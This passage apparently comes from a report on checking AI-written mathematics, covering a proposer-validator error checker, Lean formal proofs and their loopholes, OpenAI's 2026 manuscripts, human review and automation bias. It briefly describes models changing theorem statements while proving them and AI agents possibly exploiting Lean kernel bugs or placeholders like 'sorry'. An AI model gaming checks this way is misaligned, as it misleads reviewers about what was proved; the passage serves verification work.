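The proposer can report doubtful errors because the validator will filter them. The design assumes that judging a specific objection is easier than judging a whole proof. Nie and colleagues tested this on research problems with gpt-oss-120b, an older open-weight OpenAI model. Its votes ranked an invalid solution as more suspect than a valid one 68% of the time. They ranked a substantial error above one that was minor or not real 90% of the time. GPT-6 Astra classified which proposed errors were substantial, so the 90% figure partly measures agreement between two models.

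The labels can be misleading outside proofs. If the task is to find the resonance frequency in the oscillator passage, the mix-up over γ is substantial because it changes the answer. An objection that ω₀² should be k/m − γ² is not real, because it confuses the natural frequency with the frequency at which a damped oscillator swings freely. But the general instructions let the validator label a mistake minor if the solution never uses it. The incorrect plus sign and the missing square could both be labeled minor, since the worked example uses neither formula. In a textbook, both should count as substantial because readers may copy any formula.

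### The objective

OSVerify tries to reject invalid proofs without losing many valid ones. For a chosen limit τ, it aims to

maximize Pr(reject | invalid), subject to Pr(reject | valid) ≤ τ.

The first quantity is the share of invalid proofs that the system rejects. The second is the share of valid proofs that it wrongly rejects, and τ = 5% allows one in 20. Lowering the threshold rejects more proofs of both kinds, so the user chooses τ based on how harmful it would be to reject a valid proof.

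Nie and colleagues also calculate how much reading is left for people. Let p be the share of submitted proofs that are valid and R the share of invalid proofs that the system rejects. If it wrongly rejects exactly a share τ of valid proofs, an expert has to read

1 + (1 − p)(1 − R) / [p(1 − τ)]

proofs for each valid one found. If one proof in ten is valid, an expert without any filter reads ten. With τ = 5%, a system that rejects 58% of invalid proofs reduces this to about five.

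### Results at τ = 5%

Nie and colleagues deliberately used weak models, to imitate problems beyond a reviewer's ability. Putnam100 has solutions to problems from a university mathematics competition, Hard2Verify has AI-written solutions to contest problems, and FirstProof-Eval has solutions to the 20 problems in First Proof's first two rounds. The percentages show how many invalid solutions each method rejected using gpt-oss-120b:

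| | Putnam100 | Hard2Verify | FirstProof-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid solutions | 58 | 163 | 59 |
| Valid solutions | 50 | 37 | 35 |
| Single judge | 0% | 54.4% | 0% |
| Voting, 16 judgments | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| OSVerify | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| OSVerify with a trained validator | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |

The single judge found errors on Putnam100 and FirstProof-Eval, but it also rejected more than 5% of the valid solutions. It could meet the 5% limit only by passing every solution, which is why the table shows zeros. Voting means rejecting a solution when the share of negative judgments reaches a threshold, which doesn't have to be a majority.

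Rejecting a solution if any of 16 judgments was negative also exceeded the 5% limit on Putnam100 and FirstProof-Eval, with both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5-mini. On Hard2Verify, GPT-5-mini stayed within the limit under this rule and rejected 82.9% of invalid solutions, close to OSVerify's 85.7% with the same model. A simple pessimistic rule can therefore work well when the model produces few false alarms.

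The 5% limit is imprecise because FirstProof-Eval has only 35 valid solutions. The limit allows one wrongful rejection, and one in 35 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 15%. Nie and colleagues also chose the thresholds for the main results using the test solutions. In a fairer test, they set the threshold using 100 valid solutions to other Putnam problems. OSVerify then rejected 45 of the 58 invalid solutions in Putnam100 and wrongly rejected two of the 50 valid ones. Voting needed such a strict threshold that it rejected nothing. This test supports the Putnam result well, but they ran no similar test on the research problems.

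Wrong labels can also make a good reviewer look too strict. Before testing, the researchers relabeled as invalid five of the 42 solutions marked valid in Hard2Verify, and a human expert confirmed the changes. With the original labels, a perfect reviewer would have appeared to reject 12% of valid solutions, exceeding the 5% limit.

The standard for a valid proof also varies. FirstProof-Eval accepts an expert-level sketch, and it counts a gap as minor if the solution gives a coherent route and nobody has shown that the route fails. A proof that passes may still skip a difficult derivation, and referees found that AI solutions often gloss over the hardest steps. Someone checking a textbook chapter would therefore want a stricter rule.

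### Training and cost

The researchers trained the validator on 1,687 proposed errors, rewarding it for correctly judging whether each was substantial. The gain was largest on Putnam100, and many of the training examples also came from Putnam problems. No training examples came from First Proof, where the gain was about four percentage points. On Hard2Verify, the untrained validator already confirmed an error in nearly every invalid solution where the proposer had found one, so training had little to improve.

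Screening the training labels also helped. For invalid solutions, the researchers used reference answers to remove proposed errors that weren't the real fault. With this step, the trained system rejected 89.6% of invalid solutions on Putnam100 and 62.3% on FirstProof-Eval, compared with 84.8% and 60.0% without it.

OSVerify uses many more model calls than a single judge, but the extra calls alone don't explain its advantage. Increasing ordinary voting from 16 to 64 judgments changed the voting result on Putnam100 from 41.4% to 39.7% and left it at 35.6% on FirstProof-Eval. More votes give a better estimate of how often the model rejects a solution but don't help it detect new errors. Dividing the solution into smaller parts helped OSVerify, though most of the gain came from the first two rounds of division.

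On Hard2Verify, OSVerify processed about 187,000 tokens (word fragments) per solution, roughly half of them in the validator. On Putnam100, with a limit of about 128,000 tokens per solution, voting rejected 41.4% of invalid solutions, OSVerify 86.2% and the trained version 94.8%. These results are higher than those in the table because they use the best settings within that limit. Liu estimates that a run on a real paper or proof takes one to five hours.

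### Debate and rewriting

In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model discuss a solution and revise their answers. This can correct a mistaken objection, but it may not help if every copy overlooks the same error. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* instead rewrites the proof as short blocks that each state their assumptions, conclusion and argument. A model then checks whether each conclusion follows.

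Nie and colleagues tried both methods as ways to propose errors on Hard2Verify, again with τ = 5%:

| Method of finding errors | With voting | With OSVerify's validator |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-agent debate | 78.8% | 84.6% |
| Rewriting into blocks | 89.6% | 94.4% |

The validator improved both, but rewriting with ordinary voting already beat OSVerify's own proposer and validator, which rejected 84.7%. On these contest problems, how a system searched for errors mattered at least as much as how it judged them.

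A model rewriting a proof can repair a false step without noting the change, or introduce a new one. The system can compare the rewritten proof with the original and correct any differences, but this check also relies on a model. One pass over the blocks found 66% of the 24 First Proof errors, while a pass over the whole proof found 54%, a difference of about three errors. Repeated passes over the blocks raised the rate only to 71%.

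## What a computer-checked proof does and does not settle

A proof assistant such as Lean would reject a false step that an AI reviewer could miss even after a dozen readings. But Lean checks a separate version of the theorem, written as code, so somebody has to confirm that the code and the document mean the same thing.

### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians can write definitions, theorems and proofs. Most of them build on Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics that Lean has already checked. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives this example of a formal statement:

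`∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n`

The symbol ∀ means "for all", ℕ stands for the natural numbers, and the arrow means "if the first part holds, so does the second". The line means that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. This resembles Fermat's Last Theorem but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Adding the conditions a > 0 and b > 0 would fix it.

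Lean accepts the false version as a statement because its grammar is correct, much as LaTeX compiles a false equation. Lean rejects any attempted proof of that statement because no valid proof exists.

To prove a theorem, a person or a model writes a series of commands that Lean expands into a full proof. Each step applies a definition, an earlier theorem or an axiom (a claim Lean assumes without proof). A small program called the kernel then checks the proof. *Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes (Freer and Subramanian, 2026), explains that users have to trust the kernel but not the proof it checks. It therefore doesn't matter whether the proof came from an expert or an unreliable model.

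Computer checking makes it hard to overlook a condition. For example, if a proof divides both sides of an equation by m, the theorem that allows this step requires m to be nonzero, so the kernel rejects the step unless the proof also establishes that. The kernel also rejects a claim justified only as "well known", a justification Gemini used in its First Proof answers.

Models have also made Lean much easier to use. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that mathematicians with a subscription to a leading model can follow to verify their own papers.

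### The statement and its definitions

Suppose someone asks a model to verify the resonance formula from the oscillator passage, and the model proves the following theorem in Lean. If m isn't zero and γ = c/(2m), then

k/m − c²/(2m²) = k/m − 2γ².

The theorem is true, and with a plus sign on the right it would be false for any oscillator with damping. But it doesn't include the amplitude, so it shows only that two expressions are equal, not that either gives the frequency at which the amplitude peaks. A faithful theorem would define the amplitude A(ω) and state that no frequency gives a larger amplitude than ωᵣ.

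The definitions behind a statement can also differ from what a reader expects. In Mathlib, dividing any number by zero gives zero, and so does taking the square root of a negative number. If c = 8 kg/s in the oscillator passage, the resonance formula requires the square root of −7. In Mathlib this is 0, which happens to be right, because with that much damping the amplitude peaks at zero frequency.

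Mathlib's convention that division by zero gives zero doesn't always produce a sensible result. With no damping, the amplitude at the natural frequency is F₀ divided by zero. Physically, the motion would keep growing, but Mathlib gives an amplitude of zero. The faithful theorem would then be false, and trying to prove it in Lean would expose the need for a condition that excludes zero damping.

The amount of code to inspect varies widely. OpenAI's October theorem about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function has a nine-line formal statement that uses Mathlib's own definition of the function, so Leech and colleagues see little room for a misleading statement. According to Xena, a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions and supporting code that aren't in Mathlib.

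The company Axiom has proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, and the statement depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions in an AI-generated library. Buzzard hasn't met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, which are exceptional cases in the classification. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system managed to prove it.

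A computer-checked proof is good evidence against errors that would make the theorem false. For example, a wrong definition of a sporadic group would probably make the classification of finite simple groups false, and then no proof would exist. But other errors make a theorem easier to prove. If someone added the condition n = 4 to Fermat's Last Theorem, Lean could verify a correct proof of a much weaker result.

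### Incomplete proofs and faulty kernels

A Lean file can compile even if it doesn't contain a complete proof. The word `sorry` is a placeholder that makes Lean accept an unproved claim with a warning, and any theorem that relies on that claim is also unproved. An author can also add new axioms, including the claim that needs proof. The command `native_decide` settles a claim by running a compiled program, so the reader has to trust Lean's compiler as well as its kernel.

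These shortcuts are easy to find, because a text search reveals the two commands and Lean can list every axiom behind a theorem. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a company blog post, reports that the main files for OpenAI's ten August results contain no `sorry`, no added axioms and no `native_decide`. Separate files in the repository deliberately use `sorry` in place of proofs so that other people can recheck the proofs against the statements. Sienicki and Sienicki note that these placeholders don't mean the main proofs are incomplete.

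Somebody also has to compile the code, which can be difficult for a very large proof. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to examine its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Buzzard's computer ran out of memory. Buzzard declined to make any claims about the proof until Anthropic provided temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, which compiled it.

A model may also change a theorem while trying to prove it. *Updates* (gasstationmanager, 2026), a blogger's account of checking AI-written Lean proofs, describes keeping the theorem statements in a separate directory and using two programs, SafeVerify and Comparator, to check the finished proofs against them. A person who has approved the statements then doesn't have to search thousands of lines of proof for changes to them.

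The kernel can have bugs too, and a serious one could let a false theorem through. Lean's creator, de Moura, published two accounts of kernel bugs in August 2026, and he writes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that AI agents are very effective at finding such bugs. Lean now lets users recheck a proof with several separate kernels, so a false theorem would have to get past all of them. One of these kernels, con-leche, comes with a formal proof that its checking method is consistent, assuming that the underlying set theory is.

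In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Breitner, who supervised Claude's work on con-leche, considers AI agents deliberately exploiting Lean bugs a theoretical concern so far. Breitner hasn't seen an agent try it unless asked to. In November, mathematicians used con-leche when checking the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Liu estimates is about 17 million lines long.

### The October 2026 manuscripts

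About 45% of OpenAI's 722 October manuscripts came with some Lean code, according to Xena. Leech and colleagues give 42%, but they count only full Lean proofs. The count can also change, because OpenAI promised in its release announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, to add more Lean proofs as they became available.

None of the three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew over a sign error had Lean code. This is weak evidence that the papers with Lean code are more reliable, because all three withdrawals came from one mistake and more than half of all the manuscripts had no Lean code. A better reason to expect Lean to help is that it would normally reject a formal version of an argument that a sign error invalidates.

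A Lean file can also cover less than the paper it accompanies. Of the 290 theorems with Lean code that Buzzard counted, about 38 (13%) had code that didn't even state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in commutative algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, and Buzzard suspects that some of the formalisations were unfinished at release.

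Even where the code states the main theorem, somebody has to compare that statement with the original. On October 10, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original ones. A month later, Buzzard wrote that many of the papers still hadn't been through all the necessary tests, but that he had no reason to expect them to fail.

### The text around the theorem

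A computer-checked proof doesn't cover the paper's prose or typeset equations, even when the formal theorem matches the paper's main result exactly. If the Lean file proves ωᵣ² = ω₀² − 2γ² but the PDF has a plus sign, Lean won't report an error, because it doesn't process the PDF or its LaTeX source.

The written proof can also be wrong even when the theorem is true. For OpenAI's August results, a model found the arguments, people wrote the manuscripts with its help, and the model then wrote the Lean proofs. If a formal proof fills a gap in the manuscript or uses a different argument, its certificate establishes the theorem but doesn't show that the printed argument works. The eighth August result, for example, has a certificate even though one reviewer found parts of its manuscript too compressed to check.

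Readers should also check for results that nobody has formalised, such as remarks, examples, numerical values and secondary theorems. Even if the oscillator passage came with a certificate for the correct resonance formula, its answer of 4.12 rad/s would be wrong. Putting the name of the Lean theorem beside each equation it covers can prevent confusion. Readers can then see which equations have no formal proof and compare the others with the code.

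Sienicki and Sienicki also distinguish the formal theorem and the published theorem from the achievement claimed in the announcement. A theorem may be announced as the first of its kind or a major advance, but no certificate can establish either claim. Reviewers of the fifth August result, for instance, were satisfied with the mathematics but had reservations about how the manuscript described its originality and credited earlier work.

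### How often formal statements are wrong

Even experts often write formal statements that don't match the original theorem. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, formalised the main results of 50 papers from one of the top journals in pure mathematics. They wrote the statements by hand over ten months and reviewed each one in depth. They then had Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra look for remaining errors:

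| Result of the AI audits | Papers |
|---|---|
| No mathematically significant issue | 32 |
| The published theorem lacked an assumption and was false without it | 7 |
| The formal statement contained a mistake | 11 |

Eleven of the 50 formal statements (22%) were therefore wrong after experts had written and reviewed them. With so few papers, the underlying rate could be from about 13% to 35%. It may be higher for other papers in the journal, because 47 of the 50 statements came from the two easiest of five difficulty levels.

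The researchers checked the AI findings by hand and fixed the mistakes before releasing the dataset. Nobody had found another misformalisation by the time the researchers wrote the paper. By October 2, AI systems had produced accepted Lean proofs for 40 of the 50 statements. These proofs show that the 40 statements are true as written, but one of them could still be weaker than the published theorem.

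The missing assumptions in the published papers were mostly trivial. In one paper, the main theorem gives a positive probability an upper limit proportional to log ℓ. If ℓ = 1, that limit is zero, so the theorem fails. It needs ℓ ≥ 2. Another theorem is false for n = 2 and needs n ≥ 3. The human reviewers had already caught other slips, including a definition that began "least real number" where the author meant the greatest.

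Some papers also relied on unstated conventions that specialists know. A "solution" of a differential equation, for example, may have to be smooth, or it may only have to satisfy the equation in a weaker, averaged sense. When the intended meaning was unclear, Browning and colleagues asked the papers' authors. A model formalising a paper by itself might use one meaning without checking.

Browning and colleagues also give figures for FormalConjectures, Google DeepMind's collection of formal statements, most of them open problems. By October 2, it contained 3,604 statements, and its maintainers had merged 511 fixes for misformalisations. The number of fixes is 14% of the number of statements, which isn't an error rate because one statement may have needed several fixes and one fix may have corrected several statements. The share of statements that are still wrong could be well below 14%, because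 the fixed ones may now be correct, or above it, because the 511 fixes leave out mistakes that nobody has found.

Open problems are especially hard to formalise reliably because nobody can test the statement by formalising a known proof. People may notice a mistake only when a model proves a supposedly difficult conjecture with suspicious ease.

Errors are also common in the formal statements that researchers use to test AI systems. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *ReForm* that 16.4% of the human-written statements in miniF2F, a set of high-school competition problems, had errors of meaning, as did 38.5% of those in ProofNet, which draws on undergraduate textbooks. Even a tiny error, such as writing 11 instead of √11 or "less than 80" instead of "at most 80", can produce a different theorem that still compiles.

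### Automatic checks of meaning

A model that writes statements that compile may still get their meaning wrong. Chen and colleagues asked several models to formalise 644 problems from the Putnam competition, with another model judging whether each statement was faithful:

| Model | Statement compiles | Compiles and judged faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Goedel-V1-32B-Workbook | 62.1% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5 | 61.6% | 45.8% |
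| ReForm-32B | 83.1% | 62.3% |

Code from Goedel and GPT-5 compiled about equally often, but GPT-5's statements were faithful almost five times as often. ReForm did best, probably in part because it checks and revises each statement before finalizing it.

A newer system called MathForm first looks up relevant definitions in Mathlib. In *MathForm*, Pu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that at least one of its eight attempts compiled for 88.1% of problems on average, and at least one passed a consistency check for 72.4%. This kind of check is typically meant to catch mistakes such as missing assumptions, extra conditions and quantifiers in the wrong order. Reordering quantifiers can turn "every number has a larger number" into "some number is larger than every number".

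Chen and colleagues tested seven models as judges on 859 statements that experts had labeled as faithful or unfaithful. The models agreed with the experts 77.2% to 85.8% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest accuracy, but the published precision and recall imply that it approved roughly a third of the unfaithful statements, while GPT-5, which was slightly less accurate overall, approved fewer than a fifth. GPT-5 would have been the safer judge for someone relying on a certificate, because wrongly rejecting a good statement usually leads only to some extra reading.

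These judges are more than a year old, and newer ones are probably better. Even so, repeated attempts give a weak judge more chances to approve an unfaithful statement. Suppose a judge approves 25% of unfaithful statements, and a model makes eight unfaithful attempts at one problem. If the judgments are independent, the chance that the judge approves at least one is 1 − 0.75⁸, or about 90%. MathForm's 72.4% may therefore be too high.

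Averages can also hide individual mistakes. On miniF2F, human evaluators judged 86.1% of the statements from the smaller version of ReForm correct, close to the AI judge's 87.7%. But wrong approvals and wrong rejections can cancel out in an average, so the close match doesn't show that the judge was right about any particular statement.

In their audits, Browning and colleagues encouraged the models to test definitions on special cases and to prove or disprove simple consequences of each theorem. This can produce stronger evidence, because if a model disproves a formal statement in Lean, the kernel checks the disproof and nobody has to trust the model's opinion. For example, setting a, b and c to zero disproves the faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem. An unexpectedly easy proof is also a warning that a statement may be too weak.

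### Connes's conjecture and the Navier–Stokes equations

A separate proof can make a famous result less dependent on one formal statement. Mathematicians build algebras from groups, which describe symmetries. Under Connes's rigidity conjecture, the algebra determines the group for groups of a certain kind. One of OpenAI's August results disproved this conjecture. The Lean theorem states that infinitely many different groups of this kind have the same algebra.

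A mistake in the formal definition of the groups or their algebras could have undermined this conclusion. However, Sienicki and Sienicki report that a mathematician named Zhou found a pair of different groups with the same algebra. Zhou had help from GPT-5.6 Sol but worked independently of OpenAI. One such pair is enough to disprove the conjecture, so the disproof no longer depends on OpenAI's formal statement. Zhou's work doesn't confirm OpenAI's stronger claim that there are infinitely many such groups.

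In September, OpenAI proved that under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, a fluid's speed can become infinite in a finite time when a smooth outside force acts on it. The Lean certificate for the proof has about 230,000 lines. Liu records a dispute over credit and over whether the certificate's formal statement faithfully captures the original claim.

The details of such a statement matter. For example, if it allowed the force to become infinite, an infinite speed would be much less surprising. The statement also has to specify what counts as a solution, which is one of the conventions that Browning and colleagues found authors often leave unstated. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement, but specialists have to decide whether that statement expresses the intended problem.

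People also disagree about the importance of the result. Under the official description of the Millennium Prize problem, an example with a smooth outside force counts, but Liu considers the version without a force much harder and more interesting. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that infinite speeds can occur without an outside force. It comes with a Lean library of about 600,000 lines, but they had not released the numerical part of the proof when Liu wrote that month. Zero is a smooth force, so their theorem would also support OpenAI's claim if the other conditions match, but it doesn't settle whether OpenAI's own formal statement was faithful.

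## Where human review is still needed

*Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (El Louadi, 2026) reports that OpenAI's ten August results came with 20.6 megabytes of computer-checked proofs but only 55.6 kilobytes of formal statements for people to read. The statements would fill about 20 printed pages, but they are slow to read because they rely on 218 custom definitions instead of ones that mathematicians had already vetted. Four weeks after the release, people were still disputing whether one of the statements meant what it was claimed to mean.

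Software can reduce the number of equations that people need to check, but some of the remaining questions depend on what the author meant or what readers need.

### Decisions that software leaves open

A model can flag an ambiguous statement, but the author usually has to decide which reading is right. For *ResearchMath-14K* (2026), a collection of research problems, experts looked for missing conditions, definitions and quantifiers that automatic checks might overlook. They wrote notes on errors or possible revisions in 19 of about 138 reviews (13.8%). Some of these notes suggested optional edits, so the figure isn't an error rate. AI reviewers can also do much of this searching, as they did for the *Annals of Mathematics* statements, but the researchers there still had to ask some papers' authors what they meant.

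Choosing a convention also needs human review. A model can rewrite the oscillator passage to use either definition of γ throughout, but no calculation can determine which is better. A writer would choose c/(2m) for students who use Williams's notes and c/m for readers of Feynman.

AI reviewers already check whether a cited theorem applies, with mixed success. People are most useful when the model can't access the source or when the theorem's conditions are hard to verify. The proof itself may show no sign of an error, as Banerjee and Bhattacharjee note of the long, well-typeset but wrong answers to First Proof questions.

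People also have to rule on disputed reports of errors. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), an AI check flagged 29 errors in AI-written proofs. Two of the paper's authors, both with mathematical training, confirmed 26 and found the other three proofs correct. Ruling on a report is usually quick. According to Castillo-Ramirez, it takes only minutes to check one specific objection, such as a lemma that fails for n = 2, but a full check of a paper's proofs might take weeks.

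The severity of an error is harder to settle. Bianchi and colleagues' GPT-5 checker often disagreed with experts about severity, but human reviewers also disagree with each other. Of the two reviewers who assessed OpenAI's eighth August result, one recommended minor revision and the other major revision.

Finally, a person has to take responsibility for the document. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which grew out of a conference of about 60 researchers, assigns responsibility for correctness and citations exclusively to the human authors. This gives authors a reason to look for errors and readers someone to contact.

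### How many errors people find

Human reviewers miss most planted errors in the best-known experiments, which come from medicine. In one, researchers added nine major errors to each of three papers and sent them to reviewers for the *BMJ*. Between 418 and 522 reviewers examined each paper. They found an average of 2.58 to 3.0 of the errors (29% to 33%), according to *Keep calm and carry on*. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* notes that nearly a quarter of the reviewers found one error or none.

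Other experiments had similar results. *The Peer Review Process* describes a 1998 study in which no reviewer found more than five of eight planted errors. *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* mentions another test, in which 68% of reviewers didn't realize that a fictitious paper's results didn't support its conclusions. Training may not help much. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a review of 22 randomized trials, found that training had no measurable effect on the quality of reviewers' reports.

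These rates may not apply to equations. The errors were mostly in the design and reporting of medical studies, and a mathematician checking a derivation may read much more closely than a medical referee. The reviewers were also writing general reports, and AI reviewers also found far fewer errors when asked for one. It would therefore be unfair to compare the 29% to 33% directly with GPT-5.5's detection rate of about 75% for planted mathematical errors in astrophysics papers.

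Still, the experiments are a good reason not to rely on one person's general reading. If two reviewers each had a one-third chance of finding each error, and their misses were independent, they would together find about five of nine errors. Three would find about six.

### Trusting an AI's approval

A person who reads an AI's verdict may stop looking for errors or abandon a correct judgment. Researchers call this automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed data labels suggested by an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI favorably. Checking an equation takes much more effort than approving it, so the same problem could easily arise in mathematics.

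AI suggestions can mislead experts too. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated whether tumor cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. In 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of the threshold 67 times. These switches corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a correct judgment with a wrong one in 38.

Automation bias occurred in about 7% of the study's assessments (38 of 560). This figure understates the risk from bad advice because the AI was right in many of the 560. The rate of switching to a wrong answer would be higher among cases where the expert began with the right answer and the AI was wrong. Time pressure didn't make these switches more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

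The evidence on automation bias is mixed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found it and four that didn't. Five of the nine used paid online workers doing tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. Studies of experts doing their usual kind of work found weaker evidence or none. A mathematician checking a chapter in their own field may therefore be less vulnerable to it than a student would be.

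It is less clear whether fluent mathematical writing makes readers too trusting. The Leiden Declaration warns that plausible AI arguments are hard to distinguish from correct proofs, but it does not measure how much readers trust them. Knowing that a model wrote the text can also make readers less trusting. In *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025), Kevin Buzzard says he is less motivated to read such papers properly because a model is optimized for plausibility, while a human author believes what they write.

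Working through the most important equations before reading the AI's report on them is a sensible precaution, but only a partial safeguard. The medical experts also made their own estimates first, and some still changed correct answers.

### The audit of OpenAI's August results

The amount of human checking can vary within one project, as it did in the audit by Sienicki and Sienicki. By August 27, reviewers had written 18 reports on the ten results: three on the fifth, one each on the fourth, sixth and ninth, and two on each of the others. The project asked reviewers to state what they had checked, any conflicts of interest, how they had used AI, and what remained uncertain. Some reports predate the published review form, so their writers may not have had all of these instructions.

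The reviewers confirmed no lasting error in a main result, but they had checked different things:

| Result | What reviewers checked | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| First, on sphere packing | Signs, scaling and a recalculation of the main constant, ½ log₂(2π/e) ≈ 0.6044 | Fresh derivations of all the estimates |
| Seventh, on approximating distances in lattices | The reconstruction and the exponents | Some compressed calculations |
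| Ninth, on coloring graphs | The recursive construction and its growth rate | A second report |
| Tenth, with two main theorems | Both theorems | The steps of a calculation that the manuscript calls "direct" |

Agreement on the constant 0.6044 is strong evidence that this number is right, but weak evidence about estimates that nobody rederived.

Later research also strengthened the case for some results. OpenAI's seventh result is that it is hard to find a lattice point whose distance from a target is within a factor of n^(1/400) of the shortest possible. A mathematician named Song later gave a proof of a similar result for factors up to nearly n^(1/8). If Song's proof is valid and uses the same definitions and assumptions, OpenAI's conclusion follows, because a task that is hard with the looser factor is also hard with the tighter one. This supports the theorem but doesn't show that OpenAI's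 proof of it is correct.

The number of reports makes the audit look more independent than it was. One person can write several reports. Sienicki and Sienicki also organized the project, contributed to the reviews and then assessed them. They disclose these roles and their use of AI to help write and check the article. They recommend that future reports record the exact version of the manuscript, the reviewer's expertise and the scope of the check. The version matters because a correct review of an old draft may not apply to the current one.

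### What one author had checked

Tianle Liu's preprint *Kac's Walk on Rotation Matrices Mixes in Θ(n²) Steps* (2026) is unusually precise about what a person had checked and what nobody had. Kac's walk randomly turns an object in n-dimensional space. Each step chooses two of the n coordinate axes and rotates the object by a random angle in the plane they define. The preprint presents a proof that the number of steps needed to make the object's orientation nearly random grows in proportion to n².

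The easy half of the proof shows that the walk needs at least N = n(n − 1)/2 steps. Describing an orientation takes N numbers, and each step supplies one random angle, so a shorter walk can reach only a negligible share of the possible orientations. For n = 100, the minimum is 4,950 steps. A mathematician can check this argument in minutes. The hard half shows that a fixed multiple of N steps is enough. It takes about 80 pages and removes an extra factor of log n from the best earlier result.

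OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, helped produce the proof over about three days under the direction of its author, Tianle Liu, followed by a day of repairs and audits. Claude Opus 5 later made two more audit passes. Liu treated agreement among the AI agents as a reason to check further rather than as proof.

Liu reviewed the theorem statement, the cited sources, the overall structure, the main reductions and the chain of results the proof depends on. No human had rederived all the long technical arguments line by line, so Liu called the paper a preliminary proof report and asked readers for corrections.

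Disclosing which steps are unchecked shows another mathematician where to begin, but it doesn't make those steps more likely to be right. The paper also includes a map of its dependencies to help with checking. In the hard half of the proof, each step depends on the one before it, so one serious error could leave the result unproved.

### An order of work for a long document

The costs and detection rates of the different checks suggest doing the cheap automatic ones first and using people's time on what remains:

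1. Save a fixed version, then fix compilation errors, broken references and missing citations.
2. Build the symbol table. Have a person choose the conventions and state them near the beginning.
3. List which equations depend on which others.
4. Run unit checks and calculations, and compare formulas with their sources. Give an AI reviewer detailed instructions and the list of cited formulas.
5. Have a person check the definitions, the main results and the equations that many others use, preferably before reading the AI's verdict on them.
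6. Rule on the reported errors, starting with any that would affect a main result. Compare each disputed formula with the typeset page, since text extraction may have changed it.
7. Check a random sample of the remaining equations.
8. Repeat the automatic checks after making corrections. Record what people checked and what they didn't.

No experiment has tested this whole sequence, and how reviewers should divide their effort depends on the document. They should spend more of it on random sampling in a reference list, where readers use one formula at a time, and more on checking dependencies in a long proof.

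Suppose an author has ten hours to check a chapter with 300 equations. At ten minutes each, checking them all would take 50 hours. The author could instead spend four hours on the 24 most important equations, one hour on 12 reported errors at five minutes each, and five hours on 30 equations chosen at random from the rest.

### Estimating how many errors remain

If a reviewer checks 100 randomly chosen equations and finds no errors, the error rate could still be about 3%. Let p be the share of equations that are wrong. In a large document, the chance that all 100 are right is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

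p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.0295.

This is a 95% upper bound, meaning a clean sample would be unlikely if the error rate were any higher. A document with 1,000 equations could still contain about 29 wrong ones. Getting the bound below 1% would require checking about 300 equations and finding no errors. If the 30 random equations in the ten-hour plan had no errors, the bound would still be about 10%.

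The calculation assumes that the reviewer notices every error in the sample. If the reviewer noticed only one in three, roughly the rate in the *BMJ* experiment, the bound for 100 equations would rise from 3% to about 9%. The sample also has to be random rather than just the first 100 equations, because the opening pages of a chapter are often easier than the rest.

A random sample also gives every equation the same weight. A wrong definition of γ counts as one error even if 40 later equations use it, so the plan includes a separate check of the most important equations.

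A second estimate uses two reviewers who work independently. Suppose one finds 12 real errors, the other finds 10, and eight are on both lists. The first reviewer found eight of the second reviewer's 10 errors, which suggests a detection rate of 80%. If the first reviewer's 12 errors are 80% of the total, the total is

12 × 10 ÷ 8 = 15.

Together, the reviewers found 12 + 10 − 8 = 14 different errors, so the estimate is that one remains.

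Comparing two reviewers' lists of errors gives too low an estimate of the total if both reviewers tend to miss the same kinds of error. Suppose a document has 15 errors, the reviewers together find 14 of them, and the estimate is 15. If the document also had five theorems with missing conditions, which neither reviewer would notice, the lists and the estimate would be the same, but six of the 20 errors would remain. In Litvak's test, all the AI systems missed seven of the 100 planted errors, so adding more AI reviewers wouldn't have revealed them. A person and an AI reviewer may miss fewer of the same errors than two AI reviewers would, although people also overlook missing information.

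The reviewers must not see each other's lists, because copying would increase the overlap and make the estimate too low. They should also remove false alarms before counting. If they look for different kinds of error, the overlap will be small and the estimate may be too high. With numbers this small, the result is best treated as a warning about what might remain, and it doesn't justify stopping after finding one more error.

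### Competing rules

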